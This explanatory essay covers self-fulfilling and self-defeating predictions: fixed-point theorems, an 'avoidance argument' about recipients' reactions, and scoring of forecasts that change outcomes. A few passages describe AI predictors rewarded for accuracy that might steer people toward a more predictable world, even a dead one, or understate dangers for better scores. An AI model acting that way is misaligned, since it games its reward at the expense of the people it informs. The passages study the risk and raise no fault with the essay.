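# Self-fulfilling predictions and how their recipients react

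## Predictions that change what they predict

A prediction about human affairs can change the events it describes, because people hear it and act on it. The prediction is self-fulfilling if it comes true at least partly because of their reaction, and self-defeating if their reaction makes it fail. Economists, sociologists and philosophers have argued about both since the 1920s, under names that include "self-fulfilling prophecy", "reflexive prediction" and, in recent work on machine learning, "performative prediction".

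The usual example of a self-defeating prediction is a wheat forecast from a 1963 article by the philosopher Roger Buck, which Harel (2026) quotes in *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity*. An agricultural economist predicts an oversupply of wheat and a sharp drop in its price. So many growers believe the forecast and turn land over to other purposes that the oversupply never comes, and the price perhaps even rises a little.

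In 1968, Robert Rosenthal and Lenore Jacobson described a school experiment in which a prediction made itself true. King and Mertens (2023) use it as their main illustration in *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction*. The researchers gave all the children in an elementary school an intelligence test and told the teachers that it could identify pupils about to "bloom". They then named about a fifth of the children, chosen at random, as bloomers. Eight months later, the named children had made significantly greater gains in IQ than the others. The proposed explanation is that the teachers expected more of the named children and so treated them differently.

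In the school, the teachers were the recipients of the prediction, meaning the people who heard it and could act on it, while the children were the affected persons, whose lives the outcome changed. The wheat growers were both. Growers do not want the price of wheat to collapse, whereas few teachers mind a pupil doing well. That difference suggests a general argument, called the avoidance argument here: recipients will not carry out a predicted outcome they dislike, so the predictions that fulfil themselves through human action should tend to look good to their recipients. Judging this argument requires knowing which predictions count as self-fulfilling, and writers have disagreed about that from the start.

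### Must the belief be false at first?

The sociologist Robert Merton introduced the term in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948). He defined such a prophecy as "in the beginning, a false definition of the situation" which evokes new behaviour that makes the false belief come true. In his examples, a rumour of insolvency ruins a sound bank, and a student who is sure he will fail an examination worries instead of studying, and fails. Merton contrasted these cases with Halley's comet, whose orbit does not depend on astronomers' predictions.

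He included falsehood in the definition because his subject was error. It troubled him that the prophet can later cite what happened as proof of having been right all along, and he used the idea chiefly to explain how racial prejudice keeps producing its own evidence.

The requirement is hard to apply, though. In *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, Biggs (2011) describes police who believe an unruly crowd is violent and attack it, and the crowd fights back. There may have been no fact about how violent the crowd was before the police dealt with it, so their belief may not have been false. Biggs therefore replaced "false" with "false or arbitrary" and added a test of whether the crowd would have dispersed peacefully if the police had believed something else and shown restraint. If it would have, the belief made the difference, and nobody has to settle what the crowd was like beforehand. The school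 experiment shows the advantage of this wording. Some of the children named at random would surely have made large gains anyway, so the forecast about them was arbitrary rather than false, and it may still have helped them.

Buck had a more logical worry, that a prediction of one particular event cannot be false at one time and true at another. On his reading, "false at first" can only mean "would have been false if nobody had heard it". King and Mertens leave the clause out of their basic description of a self-fulfilling prophecy, which is a prediction that somehow brings about its own truth.

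Biggs also added his own requirement that at least some of the people involved think their belief merely reflected the facts, when it actually produced them. This excludes conventions such as driving on the left in Britain, where every driver knows that the practice persists because everyone expects it to. The condition suits the social pathologies that Merton wrote about, but it also excludes recipients who know exactly what their action will bring about and act because they want that result. These recipients fit the avoidance argument best, so the broader definition, which requires neither initial falsehood nor misunderstanding, is better for judging that argument.

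### Reacting to what a prediction says

Philosophers of science have also disagreed about how a prediction must be connected to its outcome. Buck used the word "reflexive" for self-fulfilling and self-defeating predictions together, and set four conditions, which in simpler words are these:

1. The prediction would have had a different truth value if its publicity had been different, for example if it had stayed private.
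2. The people involved would not have formed the beliefs that moved them without the publicity it had.
3. They believed the prediction and acted on it, or would have done so had they heard it.
4. Something about the publication or its consequences was abnormal, or at least unexpected by the predictor or by the people discussing the case.

The fourth condition looks odd beside the others, but a railway timetable may explain why it is needed. A timetable's prediction that a train will leave at nine comes true because the driver has read it, yet nobody would call this a curiosity of social science. In *Comments on Professor Roger Buck's Paper "Reflexive Predictions"* (1963), the philosopher Adolf Grünbaum, who had earlier argued against Buck's side of the question, thought it perceptive to base the idea on a tacit distinction between normal and disturbed conditions. But the condition has an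 awkward result. Suppose an economist foresees how growers will react, allows for it, and publishes a forecast that survives the reaction. If everyone in the profession expected this, nothing abnormal has happened and the forecast is not reflexive, even though it came true only because the growers heard it.

In 1973, George Romanos proposed a simpler account, in which a prediction is reflexive if and only if the way someone formulates and disseminates it is a causal factor in whether it comes true. Matthew Kopec's 2011 account drops formulation and requires only that disseminating the prediction changes the probability of the predicted event. Neither account includes a condition about what anyone believed.

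Harel objects to this family of definitions with an example about newspapers. A scientist's theory predicts that 500 newspaper reports about scientific articles will appear in some period. There would have been 480 if the prediction had not been published. The scientist publishes it in a journal, and editors at twenty newspapers run a story on it because the scientist is well known or the topic is in fashion, which brings the total to 500. Publication caused the prediction to come true, so Romanos and Kopec must count it as self-fulfilling. But the editors neither believed nor disbelieved the figure, and they need not even have understood it.

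A defender of the dissemination account could reply that the account never required anyone to believe the prediction. So Harel adds a case that involves no readers. A scholar predicts how many papers will appear in a certain group of open journals. The prediction would have been one too high, but the scholar publishes it in one of those journals, and that paper brings the total up to the predicted number.

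These odd cases raise the question of whether a self-fulfilling prediction must involve anyone's wishes. The editors would have printed the same story whether they found the number delightful or appalling. If cases like theirs count, the avoidance argument cannot apply to some self-fulfilling predictions, because nobody in those cases responds to the predicted outcome. Harel's own account excludes such cases, since it starts from agents who pursue goals, come to believe a prediction, and change their behaviour to get what they want in light of it. Under the formal definition, a theory is self-fulfilling, relative to certain predictions and certain agents, when four conditions hold: a prediction drawn from the theory was false in an earlier period and a prediction of the same quantity is true in a later one; the agents believe the later prediction; their belief explains their reaction; and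 the reaction is causally sufficient for the later prediction to be true. The definition of a self-defeating theory swaps "true" and "false".

Replacing publicity with belief seems right here. Growers can read a forecast for years and ignore it, then start to act on it only once they trust the economist, even though the way it is published hasn't changed.

Harel also returns indirectly to Merton's sequence, in which a prediction is false at first and true later. Buck's logical worry does not arise, because the comparison is between two predictions from one theory. Harel prefers this comparison to asking what would have happened without the prediction, arguing that nobody can verify the answer. This argument is less convincing. A theory of wheat prices can do well one year and badly the next because of the weather, so blaming the growers' reaction still requires judging what the price would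 have been without that reaction. The school experiment also provides an estimate of this kind, because the children the researchers did not name show roughly how the named ones would have done had the researchers kept quiet. Biggs calls this the strongest method available, but warns that teachers in later repetitions may have become suspicious when psychologists arrived with a list of gifted pupils. The estimate applies to groups, not to individual children, but it is still evidence about what would have happened without the prediction.

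The baseline is what would have happened if no one had announced a prediction. Most forecasts in economics or politics have no control group, so people can only argue about what the baseline was.

### A forecast that survives its own publication

After her failed forecast, the wheat economist might allow for the growers' cutbacks next time and announce a normal harvest. The growers, reassured, would then plant as much as ever, and the glut would come. The Austrian economist Oskar Morgenstern concluded from difficulties like this, in a 1928 thesis, that economic forecasting was impossible with the tools of economic theory and statistics alone. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) recount in *Performative Prediction* that he believed any forecast with enough authority and reach would cause economic activity that changed the outcome it predicted.

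In *The Predictability of Social Events*, Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) examined when a public prediction can still come true after people have reacted to it, using a commodity's price as their example. Herbert Simon examined the same question for election forecasts, which can draw voters towards the expected winner (a bandwagon effect) or the expected loser (an underdog effect).

Their reasoning needs only one piece of notation. Let *p* be the announced prediction and *y* the outcome that follows, both on a scale from 0 to 1, such as a candidate's share of the vote. The response function *R* gives the outcome for each possible announcement:

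*y* = *R*(*p*)

*R* includes everything that happens between the announcement and the result: how many people hear the prediction, how far they believe it, and what they then do. The economist Alfonso Palacio-Vera (2023) points out in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* that a forecast people fully believe has a different response function from one they half believe, and therefore a different correct value.

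A prediction *p* stays correct after people have reacted to it if *R*(*p*) = *p*, and is then called a fixed point. The three economists showed that at least one fixed point exists whenever the outcome has a lower and an upper limit and *R* is continuous between them, meaning that a small change in the announcement never makes the outcome jump.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner present the proof as a drawing exercise. The bottom of a square shows the announced prediction, from 0 to 1, and the left side shows the outcome, also from 0 to 1. On the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right, the outcome equals the prediction. A point anywhere on the left edge marks the outcome that follows if the forecaster announces 0, and a point anywhere on the right edge marks the outcome that follows an announcement of 1. Any line drawn between these two points without lifting the pencil or leaving the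 square starts on or above the diagonal and ends on or below it, so it must touch the diagonal at some point, where the prediction comes true.

The difference *R*(*p*) − *p* is at least zero when *p* = 0 and at most zero when *p* = 1. Because the difference is continuous, it must equal zero for some *p* from 0 to 1. Brouwer's fixed point theorem, a result in topology, gives the same conclusion for forecasts of several quantities at once.

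Suppose that voters like to back a winner, and that *R*(*p*) = 0.1 + 0.8*p*. Each additional point in the forecast then adds 0.8 of a point to the result. Now suppose instead that voters rally to whoever is behind, and that *R*(*p*) = 0.9 − 0.8*p*.

| Announced share *p* | Result if the reaction reinforces, 0.1 + 0.8*p* | Result if the reaction opposes, 0.9 − 0.8*p* |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
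| 0.3 | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.66 | 0.34 |
| 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.18 |

The fixed point is the value of *p* at which the formula equals *p*. In the reinforcing case, *p* = 0.1 + 0.8*p* gives 0.2*p* = 0.1, and in the opposing case, *p* = 0.9 − 0.8*p* gives 1.8*p* = 0.9. In both cases *p* is 0.5. A forecast can therefore come true even when people react against it. The wheat economist could in principle have announced a smaller fall in price, chosen so that growers would cut back just enough for the price to fall by that amount.

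A forecaster who announces 0.7 misses by 0.04 if voters reinforce the forecast and by 0.36 if they oppose it. Reinforcing reactions reduce the error, so a poor forecast can look fairly good.

The forecaster need not find the fixed point by trial and error, announcing a figure, watching it fail and correcting it. Buck thought the theorem required this, and Grunberg and Modigliani (1965) replied in *Reflexive Prediction* that he had misunderstood it. Successive corrections converge on 0.5 in both of the cases above, but they don't always converge. If voters oppose the forecast more strongly, with *R*(*p*) = 1.25 − 1.5*p*, cut off at 0 and 1, a forecast of 0.6 produces a result of 0.35. A forecaster who then announces each result as the next forecast gets 0.725, then about 0.16, and eventually alternates between 0 and 1 forever, although a forecast of 0.5 would have been correct on the first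 day.

But a forecaster has to know *R* to make that announcement. Palacio-Vera calls this a stringent demand, since it includes knowing how far people will believe the forecast, and concludes that public forecasters may never find the correct value even where it exists.

### Where the curve breaks

The assumption of continuity has drawn most of the criticism. Suppose a candidate's supporters turn out in force unless the forecast puts her ahead, in which case they stay at home. She then gets 0.8 of the vote if the forecast is 0.5 or lower, and 0.2 if it is higher. No fixed point exists, because the curve jumps over the diagonal. Harel collects real cases from earlier critics. In one, shops charge $39.99 because many customers balk at $40, so demand may drop suddenly at that price. In another, a town has ten voters, so a candidate's share can take only eleven values, and a curve cannot be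 continuous over a scale with gaps.

The ten-voter objection is sound but matters little in a large country, where a forecast that is off by one vote would satisfy everyone. Thresholds are a more serious problem, though less so when they differ from person to person. If one voter loses interest at 0.48, another at 0.51 and another at 0.55, the total changes more gradually than it would if they all shared one threshold. Some people also react in ways no one could foresee, or set out to prove the forecaster wrong. Harel, who distinguishes three kinds of self-defeating reaction, argues that a correct public forecast is never possible in such cases.

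Some of the difficulty disappears if forecasts only have to be right on average. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that a forecaster can find such forecasts efficiently, however abruptly outcomes respond to them, as long as the outcomes lie in a bounded range. The method relies on randomness. In the example with the jump, a forecaster could pick 0.50 or 0.51 at close to even odds, and the average forecast and average result would both be about 0.505. Each forecast would still miss by about 0.3, so this is a much weaker success than a fixed point. Jordan (1980), however, in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that in a model of a whole economy under uncertainty, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

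### Several fixed points, and whether any of them is good

The pencil has to touch the diagonal once, but it may do so more often. Take the curve

*R*(*p*) = *p* − 1.5(*p* − 0.1)(*p* − 0.5)(*p* − 0.9)

The second term is zero at 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, so all three are fixed points. Between them the curve leaves the diagonal, so an announcement of 0.3 leads to 0.264, and one of 0.7 leads to 0.736. This shape arises when people want to do what they expect most others to do. Palacio-Vera calls such people "trackers", as in a bank run, and those who do the opposite "hermits", as in a traffic jam. He finds that for a large group of trackers who fully believe the forecaster, a correct public prediction is possible even where a correct private one is not.

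Let *y* be the share of a town's residents who come to a street festival, which is dull when empty and fun when full. A forecast of either 0.1 or 0.9 will be correct. Now suppose that *y*, with the same curve, is the share of residents who join in looting during a blackout, where each person is bolder the more others he expects to join. The same two forecasts are correct, but most of the town would dread the higher one. *R* relates announcements to outcomes and does not include what anyone thinks of those outcomes, so the theorem of 1954 gives no reason to expect that a fixed point is good for the recipients, the affected persons or anybody else. The theorem also does not determine which fixed point a predictor will end up announcing.

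Perdomo reaches a related conclusion about accuracy. A predictor can pass every test of calibration (the agreement between forecasts and what happens on average) and still explain none of the variation in outcomes, while another predictor, by influencing people differently, would have produced outcomes that were easier to predict. Perdomo uses "undesirable" to describe the quality of the forecasts, not human welfare. But the point applies more broadly, since agreement between prediction and outcome is a modest achievement when the prediction helped produce the outcome.

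A forecast can be a fixed point without changing the outcome. For the voters who like a winner, *R*(*p*) = 0.1 + 0.8*p*. If the baseline, meaning the result without a forecast, is 0.5, then a forecast of 0.5 is correct and changes nothing. If the baseline is 0.4, the same forecast raises the result to 0.5 and is self-fulfilling in the full sense. A forecaster who announced the baseline of 0.4 would be slightly wrong, because the result would be 0.42. *R* is the same in both cases, so in general it doesn't determine the baseline. But for Halley's comet, *R* is a flat line, and the only fixed point is the baseline.

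## Why people rarely fulfil a prediction they dislike

A woman who works in an office wants to open a bakery. She asks a very good forecaster where she will be in two years. The forecaster has three candidate answers: she owns a thriving bakery, she has the same office job, or she is bankrupt after borrowing from a bad lender to open a shop that was too big. All three are still possible, because she has enough savings for a small shop, she has not yet handed in her notice, and the lender has made her an offer.

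Her reactions decide which of these answers the forecaster can announce and still be right:

| Announced answer | What she does | Where she is in two years | True? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thriving bakery | Opens a small shop with her savings | Thriving bakery | Yes |
| Same office job | Stays where she is | Same office job | Yes |
| Bankruptcy after the loan | Refuses the loan and stays where she is | Same office job | No |

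Two of the three answers are fixed points, but bankruptcy is not, because the woman's wishes shape the response function. She would rather keep her job than go bankrupt, so if she is told that she will go bankrupt, she does something that avoids it. A forecaster who has to be right therefore cannot predict bankruptcy, even to harm her.

### The argument in five premises

The general version of the avoidance argument needs five premises:

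1. The prediction influences the outcome only through what recipients choose to do.
2. Recipients choose what they expect to serve their goals.
3. They hear the prediction in time and understand it.
4. They have an action that would prevent the outcome.
5. The action that is best for each recipient is also the one that prevents the outcome.

Conclusion: a preventable outcome that recipients dislike cannot be a self-fulfilling prediction.

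Suppose that a forecaster announces such an outcome. The recipients learn of it while there is still time to act (premise 3), and they can do something that would stop it (premise 4). Doing so is also best for each of them (premise 5), so they do it (premise 2). Nothing else that the announcement sets off can bring the outcome about (premise 1). The outcome therefore does not happen, so the prediction does not fulfil itself.

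"Dislike" has to be comparative here, so a recipient dislikes an outcome if she would prefer the result of preventing it, including the costs of doing so. The woman may find her office job dreary without disliking it in this sense, if every alternative looks worse to her.

In her case, premise 1 means that a forecast can ruin her only through something she decides to do, such as signing for the loan. Expectation effects count against this premise, because Merton's student, who is sure he will fail and worries instead of studying, does not choose to worry. Resignation counts against premise 2, which is also the starting point of Harel's account, because someone who has given up is no longer choosing between her options.

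Premise 3 is harder to satisfy than it looks. If the forecaster tells the woman that she will be bankrupt but doesn't mention the loan, she may well accept the lender's offer to have some cash in reserve. The premise can also fail when drawbacks are hidden, since recipients can't object to a drawback they don't know about.

Belief is not on the list, and it doesn't need to be. If the woman thinks the forecaster is a fraud, she does whatever she would have done anyway. That may be to take the loan and go bankrupt, but then the prediction came true without having influenced her. Disbelief costs her the benefit of the warning, but it does not turn the warning into a self-fulfilling prediction. (She might take the loan out of spite, to prove the forecaster wrong, but then she is hardly serving her goals.)

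Even if all five premises are true, a self-fulfilling credit score can still harm the borrower. The conclusion covers only outcomes that the recipient of a prediction dislikes. Here the recipient is the lender, who may not care what happens to a borrower after turning them down for a low score.

### Who has made the argument

Parts of the argument appear in an online discussion about Predict-O-Matic, an imaginary prediction machine from a parable by Abram Demski. John Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, compares the machine to a well-known stock analyst who thinks that a company's shares are overvalued and will still be overvalued in a month. If the analyst publishes an article saying so, investors will sell and the shares will no longer be overvalued. So the analyst drops the article and looks for one that will still be true after people have read it. The table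 of the woman's three answers shows the same check on a smaller scale. The avoidance argument adds that the articles the analyst will have to drop are those that predict something readers dislike and can prevent.

Maxwell comes closer to the argument in a follow-up, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness* (2019), which describes operators who keep asking a machine the same question. Its answer changes each time because it accounts for how they will react to the previous one. Eventually it settles by accident on one answer, a fixed point. A more capable machine might predict this whole exchange and give the final answer at once. But if its forecast is detailed enough, Maxwell writes, people will see the exchange in it, "which could allow us to avoid an unwanted outcome".

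That remark covers premises 3 and 4 and the beginning of the conclusion. The word "could" matters because a person may see how a bad outcome comes about but have no way to stop it, or no reason to be the one who does.

In the comments on Maxwell's first post, Demski describes how people could come to fulfil predictions they like. Someone often asks a machine what they are going to do, and tends to do what it predicts if they can understand how. The machine's forecasts and the person's habits then settle into a pattern that favours "the predictions which work the best as suggestions". A prediction of bankruptcy would work very poorly as a suggestion, so the person would probably not fulfil it. Demski doesn't draw that conclusion, though, and a person who tends to do whatever a machine predicts is a doubtful example of someone pursuing their own goals.

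In *Prediction can be Outer Aligned at Optimum*, Lukas Finnveden argues that a machine can predict perfectly without working against human goals, but makes an exception for predictions that affect the future, and is pessimistic about those. A machine rewarded for accuracy might do best by announcing whatever leads people to make the world more predictable, and a world in which everyone is dead is fairly predictable. Finnveden adds that several answers may be equally accurate, so anyone checking whether such a machine is safe has to check them all. Nothing in the post suggests that people would refuse to carry out the bad predictions. One commenter says that humans could notice the problem and refuse to be part of "a weird loop of self-fulfilling prediction", but that refusal applies to any such loop, including one with a good outcome.

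None of these writers sets out the whole argument, so the version in five premises is a reconstruction.

### What the recipient has to believe

If the woman is certain that she will be bankrupt in two years, she should expect bankruptcy with or without the loan, and refusing it looks pointless. She refuses because she has interpreted the forecast as a conditional prediction that she will go bankrupt if she takes the loan, and she believes she is free to turn it down.

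This conditional prediction is still true after she refuses. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) gives a general condition under which this works. Let *F* be the forecast, *A* the action people take and *Y* the outcome. The outcome given the action is "forecast-invariant" if

*P*(*Y* | *A*, do(*F*)) = *P*(*Y* | *A*)

where do(*F*) means that someone announces the forecast *F*. In words, once it is settled what people do, the chance of each outcome no longer depends on what they heard beforehand. This is premise 1 in mathematical form. The paper's illustration is a simplified epidemic, in which people choose whichever action has the lower forecast number of infections. The forecaster announces an outbreak if they take no measures and none if they do. People take the measures, the outbreak does not come, and the forecast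 was correct.

So "understand" in premise 3 has to mean that recipients also understand they can depart from the predicted course of events. People may not always hear predictions that way, especially from a source with great authority.

Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, ran a relevant experiment with 1,305 participants in four studies. In the basic task, each participant chose between taking two boxes, A and B, and taking only Box B. Box A held one dollar, and Box B held either three dollars or nothing. The researchers said that an AI system had already predicted the choice, and that Box B held the three dollars only if the system had predicted that the participant would take Box B alone. The participant's choice could not change the contents, so taking both boxes always paid a dollar more.

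In the second study, 45% of participants took only Box B, or 42% if they had first exchanged a few messages with the system. When a random device filled the box, 15.3% did so. The system did not actually predict anyone's choice. Many people apparently treated their choice as tied to a prediction merely because they were told the system had made one.

Whether participants were serving their goals depends on how accurate they thought the system was. Someone who thinks it is right with probability *a*, and treats her own choice as evidence of what it predicted, expects 3*a* dollars from Box B alone and 1 + 3(1 − *a*) dollars from both boxes. Box B alone therefore has the higher expected payoff only if *a* is more than two-thirds. Participants' average estimate was about 62%, which is below that threshold, and those who took one box gave similar estimates to those who took both. This is some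 evidence against premise 2, though averages can hide a lot of variation.

People's choices about the dollar are not evidence that they fulfil predictions they dislike. They did not know what the system had predicted when they chose, and those who gave up the dollar were presumably hoping for the fuller box.

The fourth study is closer to a real self-fulfilling prediction. Participants played five rounds and learned after each one what the system had predicted. For one group it always predicted that they would take both boxes, so Box B was always empty. Over the rounds, fewer of them took Box B alone, so the prediction came true more often. Naito and Shirado call this pattern self-fulfilling, but we would also expect it from premise 2, because an empty box is worth less than a dollar. However, 30.6% still chose only the empty box in the last round, which is hard to reconcile with premise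 2.

### One recipient and many

Most of the argument depends on premise 5 when a prediction has many recipients. The premise adds very little when the woman is the only recipient, because if preventing the outcome is worth the trouble to her, then preventing it is the best thing for her to do.

*Performative Prediction on Games and Mechanism Design* (Góis, Mofakhami and colleagues, 2024) studies a model in which the members of a group can each give something up to help avert a shared disaster. If too few help, everyone risks losing what they have. A forecaster publicly predicts what each member will do, and each then chooses the best response to the predicted behaviour of the others. When everybody fully trusts the forecaster, and nobody is indifferent between helping and not helping, a prediction fulfils itself if and only if it is a strict Nash equilibrium, meaning that anyone who alone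 acted differently would do worse.

To see what this means for the avoidance argument, suppose three neighbours each have property worth 10 on a river that is about to flood. Two people working together can build a barrier in time, at a cost of 1 each. Without a barrier, the neighbours have a 90% chance of all losing everything, so each would keep 1 on average.

| Announced prediction | What the neighbours do | Expected payoffs | True? |
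|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody works | Nobody works, because one person alone cannot build the barrier | 1, 1, 1 | Yes |
| Ann and Ben work, Cara does not | Ann and Ben work, because each knows the barrier depends on them | 9, 9, 10 | Yes |
| All three work | Nobody works, because each thinks the other two are enough | 1, 1, 1 | No |

All three neighbours dread the first outcome, and any two of them could prevent it. The prediction comes true anyway, because anyone who works alone puts in the effort and still gets flooded. The most cheerful of the three predictions doesn't prevent the flood either, because it leads everyone to stay at home.

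As Góis and colleagues note, a prediction that nobody will help is always self-fulfilling in this model if one helper is never enough. Bank runs and share sales before a predicted fall also count against premise 5, because the action that protects each person differs from the one that would protect everyone. The avoidance argument is therefore much more reliable for predictions about one person's life than for predictions about crowds.

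### Bad news that stays true

Suppose the woman's employer is about to fail, and the forecaster tells her that her office will close within eighteen months. She would much rather it stayed open, but nothing she or her colleagues can do will save it, and it closes within that time.

This case is not a counterexample to the avoidance argument, because premise 4 does not hold and the prediction was not self-fulfilling. The office would have closed even if the forecaster had said nothing. The response function is flat, as it is for predictions of the return of Halley's comet. A forecaster can therefore build up a long record of accurate gloomy predictions without causing any of the bad outcomes. The prediction may still help the woman, who now has eighteen months to find another job.

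It can be hard to know in advance which outcomes belong in this category. Harel imagines a physicist who correctly calculates that an asteroid is on course to hit the Earth in 100 days and that no existing technology can stop it. The physicist publishes the prediction, people believe it, and an engineer responds by inventing a way to prevent the collision. Harel uses the story to argue that creative reactions make some predictions impossible. The story also supports the avoidance argument, because recipients may be able to prevent an outcome in ways that neither they nor the predictor know about yet.

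The opposite mistake, where people wrongly think nothing can be done, is more worrying. Even then, the prediction is self-fulfilling only if hearing it stopped them from acting. If they would have done nothing anyway, the prediction was correct but didn't cause the outcome.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Someone who accepts the argument may slide from its conclusion to something stronger. There are three separate claims here:

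- Recipients will not fulfil a prediction of a bad outcome that they can prevent.
- The predictions that do fulfil themselves look acceptable to recipients.
- Announcing a prediction leaves recipients better off than saying nothing.

The five premises establish the first claim but support the second only in a weak sense. For example, suppose a thriving bakery is worth 10 to the woman, the office job 6 and bankruptcy 0. Before she hears any forecast, she thinks a bakery would thrive with probability *q* and otherwise bankrupt her. Opening one is then worth 10*q* to her, so she will do it only if *q* is above 0.6.

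If *q* is 0.5, she expects the bakery to be worth only 5, so when the forecaster announces that she will still be in the office, she sees no reason to prove the forecaster wrong. The prediction comes true, and she finds it acceptable. But she could have had a life worth 10, and she would have chosen it if the forecaster had announced the bakery instead.

"Acceptable" therefore means no worse than the alternatives the recipient knows about, judged by what she knows when she hears the prediction. That can be a low standard. A defendant choosing between two grim plea bargains will readily fulfil a prediction that he will take the less grim one. The recipient's family, or she herself years later, may judge the same outcome very differently.

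The third claim does not follow from the premises, because none of them mentions the baseline. The next table shows how much the woman gains or loses from each correct prediction, compared with the baseline.

| Baseline | Forecaster announces the bakery | Forecaster announces the office job |
|---|---|---|
| Thriving bakery | 0 | −4 |
| Same office job | +4 | 0 |
| Bankruptcy | +10 | +6 |

The loss of 4 could come about innocently. Suppose *q* is 0.7, so the woman is about to open her bakery, and suppose the bakery would have thrived. The forecaster tells her that she will be in the same office in two years. She takes this as a sign that the bakery would not work, her confidence drops below 0.6, and she stays. All five premises can hold here. The forecast is correct and she is content to fulfil it, but she would have been better off if she had never asked for it.

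A forecaster who always announces the office job leaves her better off by 6 if she was heading for bankruptcy and worse off by 4 if she was heading for the bakery. On average she gains only if the first case is more than two-thirds as likely as the second. The avoidance argument doesn't establish how likely either case is.

Stuart Armstrong argues in *Predicting perverse donors* that we can assume the baseline is fairly close to the forecast only if the prediction doesn't change behaviour much. He is writing about powerful AI predictors, which might lead people to strategies they would never have thought of. This could happen if predictions involving such strategies confirm themselves more reliably than mundane ones, and if the predictor can find them. The resulting future could be much better or much worse than the baseline.

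Maxwell's follow-up post suggests getting the missing information by asking both what will happen if people ignore the prediction and what will happen if they take a particular action. From the first answer, the woman would learn where she was heading anyway. She could then ask whether a small bakery would thrive, which is probably what she wanted to know all along.

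## Warnings that prevent what they warn of

A river is rising, and a household near it has sandbags in the garage. The chance of water damage is 60% if the household leaves them there and 5% if it lays them across the doors. Laying them takes a cold, wet evening, so the household does it only if the forecast chance of damage is 10% or more.

No number stays correct once the forecaster has announced it. If the household hears 60%, it lays the sandbags and the chance becomes 5%. If it hears 5%, it stays indoors and the chance is 60%. Any other number is also wrong, because the actual chance is always one of these two. The response function *R*(*p*) is 0.60 for any forecast below 0.10 and 0.05 for any forecast of 0.10 or more. It drops from above the diagonal to below it at 0.10 without touching it, so it has no fixed point. This result depends on the household's threshold. A more nervous household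 that acted at 4% would lay its sandbags on hearing 5%, and the forecast would be right.

Laying sandbags is a preventive action, meaning one that makes the predicted bad event less likely. The avoidance argument works best for actions of this kind. The household dislikes water damage, hears of the risk in time, can reduce it and gains by doing so. But prevention makes the forecaster's record look worse. If 100 such households hear that their risk is 60%, about five will have damage, and the forecast will look twelve times too high. The growers in Buck's example also made the wheat forecast wrong by believing it.

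### A forecast that counts the reaction

Suppose the forecaster instead announces "5%, because you will lay sandbags". A reader who understands this knows that the figure assumes she will lay them, and that her risk is much higher if she doesn't. She lays the sandbags, and the forecast stays correct. The bare figure of 5% failed because the household took it as its risk if it did nothing.

The forecaster could also try "60%, because you will not lay sandbags", but the same reader would lay them if she knows what they can do. She acts when the risk is 10%, so she evidently considers the work at most about a tenth as bad as the damage, and here it cuts her risk by 55 percentage points. So only the announcement with the good outcome stays accurate once she reacts to it, as the avoidance argument implies.

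This solution fails if a neighbour passes the forecast on as "they're saying 5%", because the next household then stays indoors instead of laying sandbags, and its risk is 60%. Stating the risk both with and without sandbags is safer, as long as the forecaster has no reason to distort either figure.

### Weak, strong and vicious reactions

Harel sorts self-defeating reactions by whether anyone could have predicted them and whether people reacted in order to make the forecast fail.

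A weak reaction is predictable and has some other purpose, such as keeping the carpet dry. A correct public prediction may still be possible, depending on how the response varies with the prediction. If the forecaster gives the single household only a number, the prediction cannot be correct. But it can be correct if the forecaster tells a whole town what share of its houses will have damage, and the households' thresholds for laying sandbags are spread evenly between 0 and 20%. On hearing 16%, four-fifths of the households lay sandbags. The risk is 5% for houses with sandbags and 60% for those without, so the average is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 60% = 16%, as forecast.

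But if the forecast had been 20%, every household would have acted, and only 5% of houses would have been damaged. The correct forecast leads to about three times as much damage as the exaggerated one, so a forecaster who cares about the town has a reason to exaggerate.

Harel's real-world example of a self-defeating prediction is that the snow leopard would soon die out, which many scientists expected decades ago. Governments and conservation groups responded, and in 2017 the International Union for Conservation of Nature declared the species no longer endangered. Most of that response was probably weak in Harel's sense, since protecting a threatened animal is fairly predictable.

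A strong reaction is one that nobody could have predicted, although the people reacting don't care whether the forecast fails. An example is the engineer who invents a way to stop the asteroid. Harel concludes that correct public prediction is always impossible in such cases, because the forecaster cannot define the response function. "Always" seems too strong, since a fixed point can exist even if nobody knows where it is. A physicist who announced that somebody would find a way to deflect the asteroid might be right by luck. Harel concedes that creative people also upset forecasts that nobody reacts to, but argues that a prediction can provoke inventions that would otherwise be very unlikely.

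In a vicious reaction, people set out to make the forecast fail. Harel models this as a game in which a scientist announces a value and an opponent who controls the outcome then picks a different one, so the scientist always loses. Grunberg and Modigliani had compared such reactions to a game of matching coins in which one player has to show his coin first, but doubted that they mattered in practice. Harel answers with the example of wheat growers who want a government economist to raise a controlled price. They grow less than the economist forecast and accept a poor season so that the shortage discredits the economist. Harel suspects that some real shortages after price controls arise this way, but admits this would be hard to verify because the firms would hide it.

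Vicious reactions don't support the avoidance argument, because people who want to embarrass a forecaster will prove a pleasant forecast wrong as readily as a grim one.

### When the best score goes to an understatement

In the cases so far, the forecaster has announced a danger and lost accuracy by doing so. A forecaster rewarded for accuracy may play down the danger to avoid that loss.

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. Neither figure is a fixed point, because a forecast of 90% brings extra care, which lowers the risk to 20%, while a forecast of 20% brings none and leaves the risk at 90%. If a predictor were trained by gradient descent, which repeatedly nudges forecasts towards observed outcomes, its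 forecasts would keep moving back and forth across the 70% line.

The forecast that scores best is exactly 70%. Squared error, a common way of scoring forecasts, shows why. Count a death as 1 and a survival as 0, subtract the forecast, and square the difference, so that lower scores are better. If the forecast is *p* and the actual risk is *r*, the expected error is

*r*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *r*)*p*²

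| Forecast | Extra care? | Actual risk of death | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | No | 90% | 0.58 |
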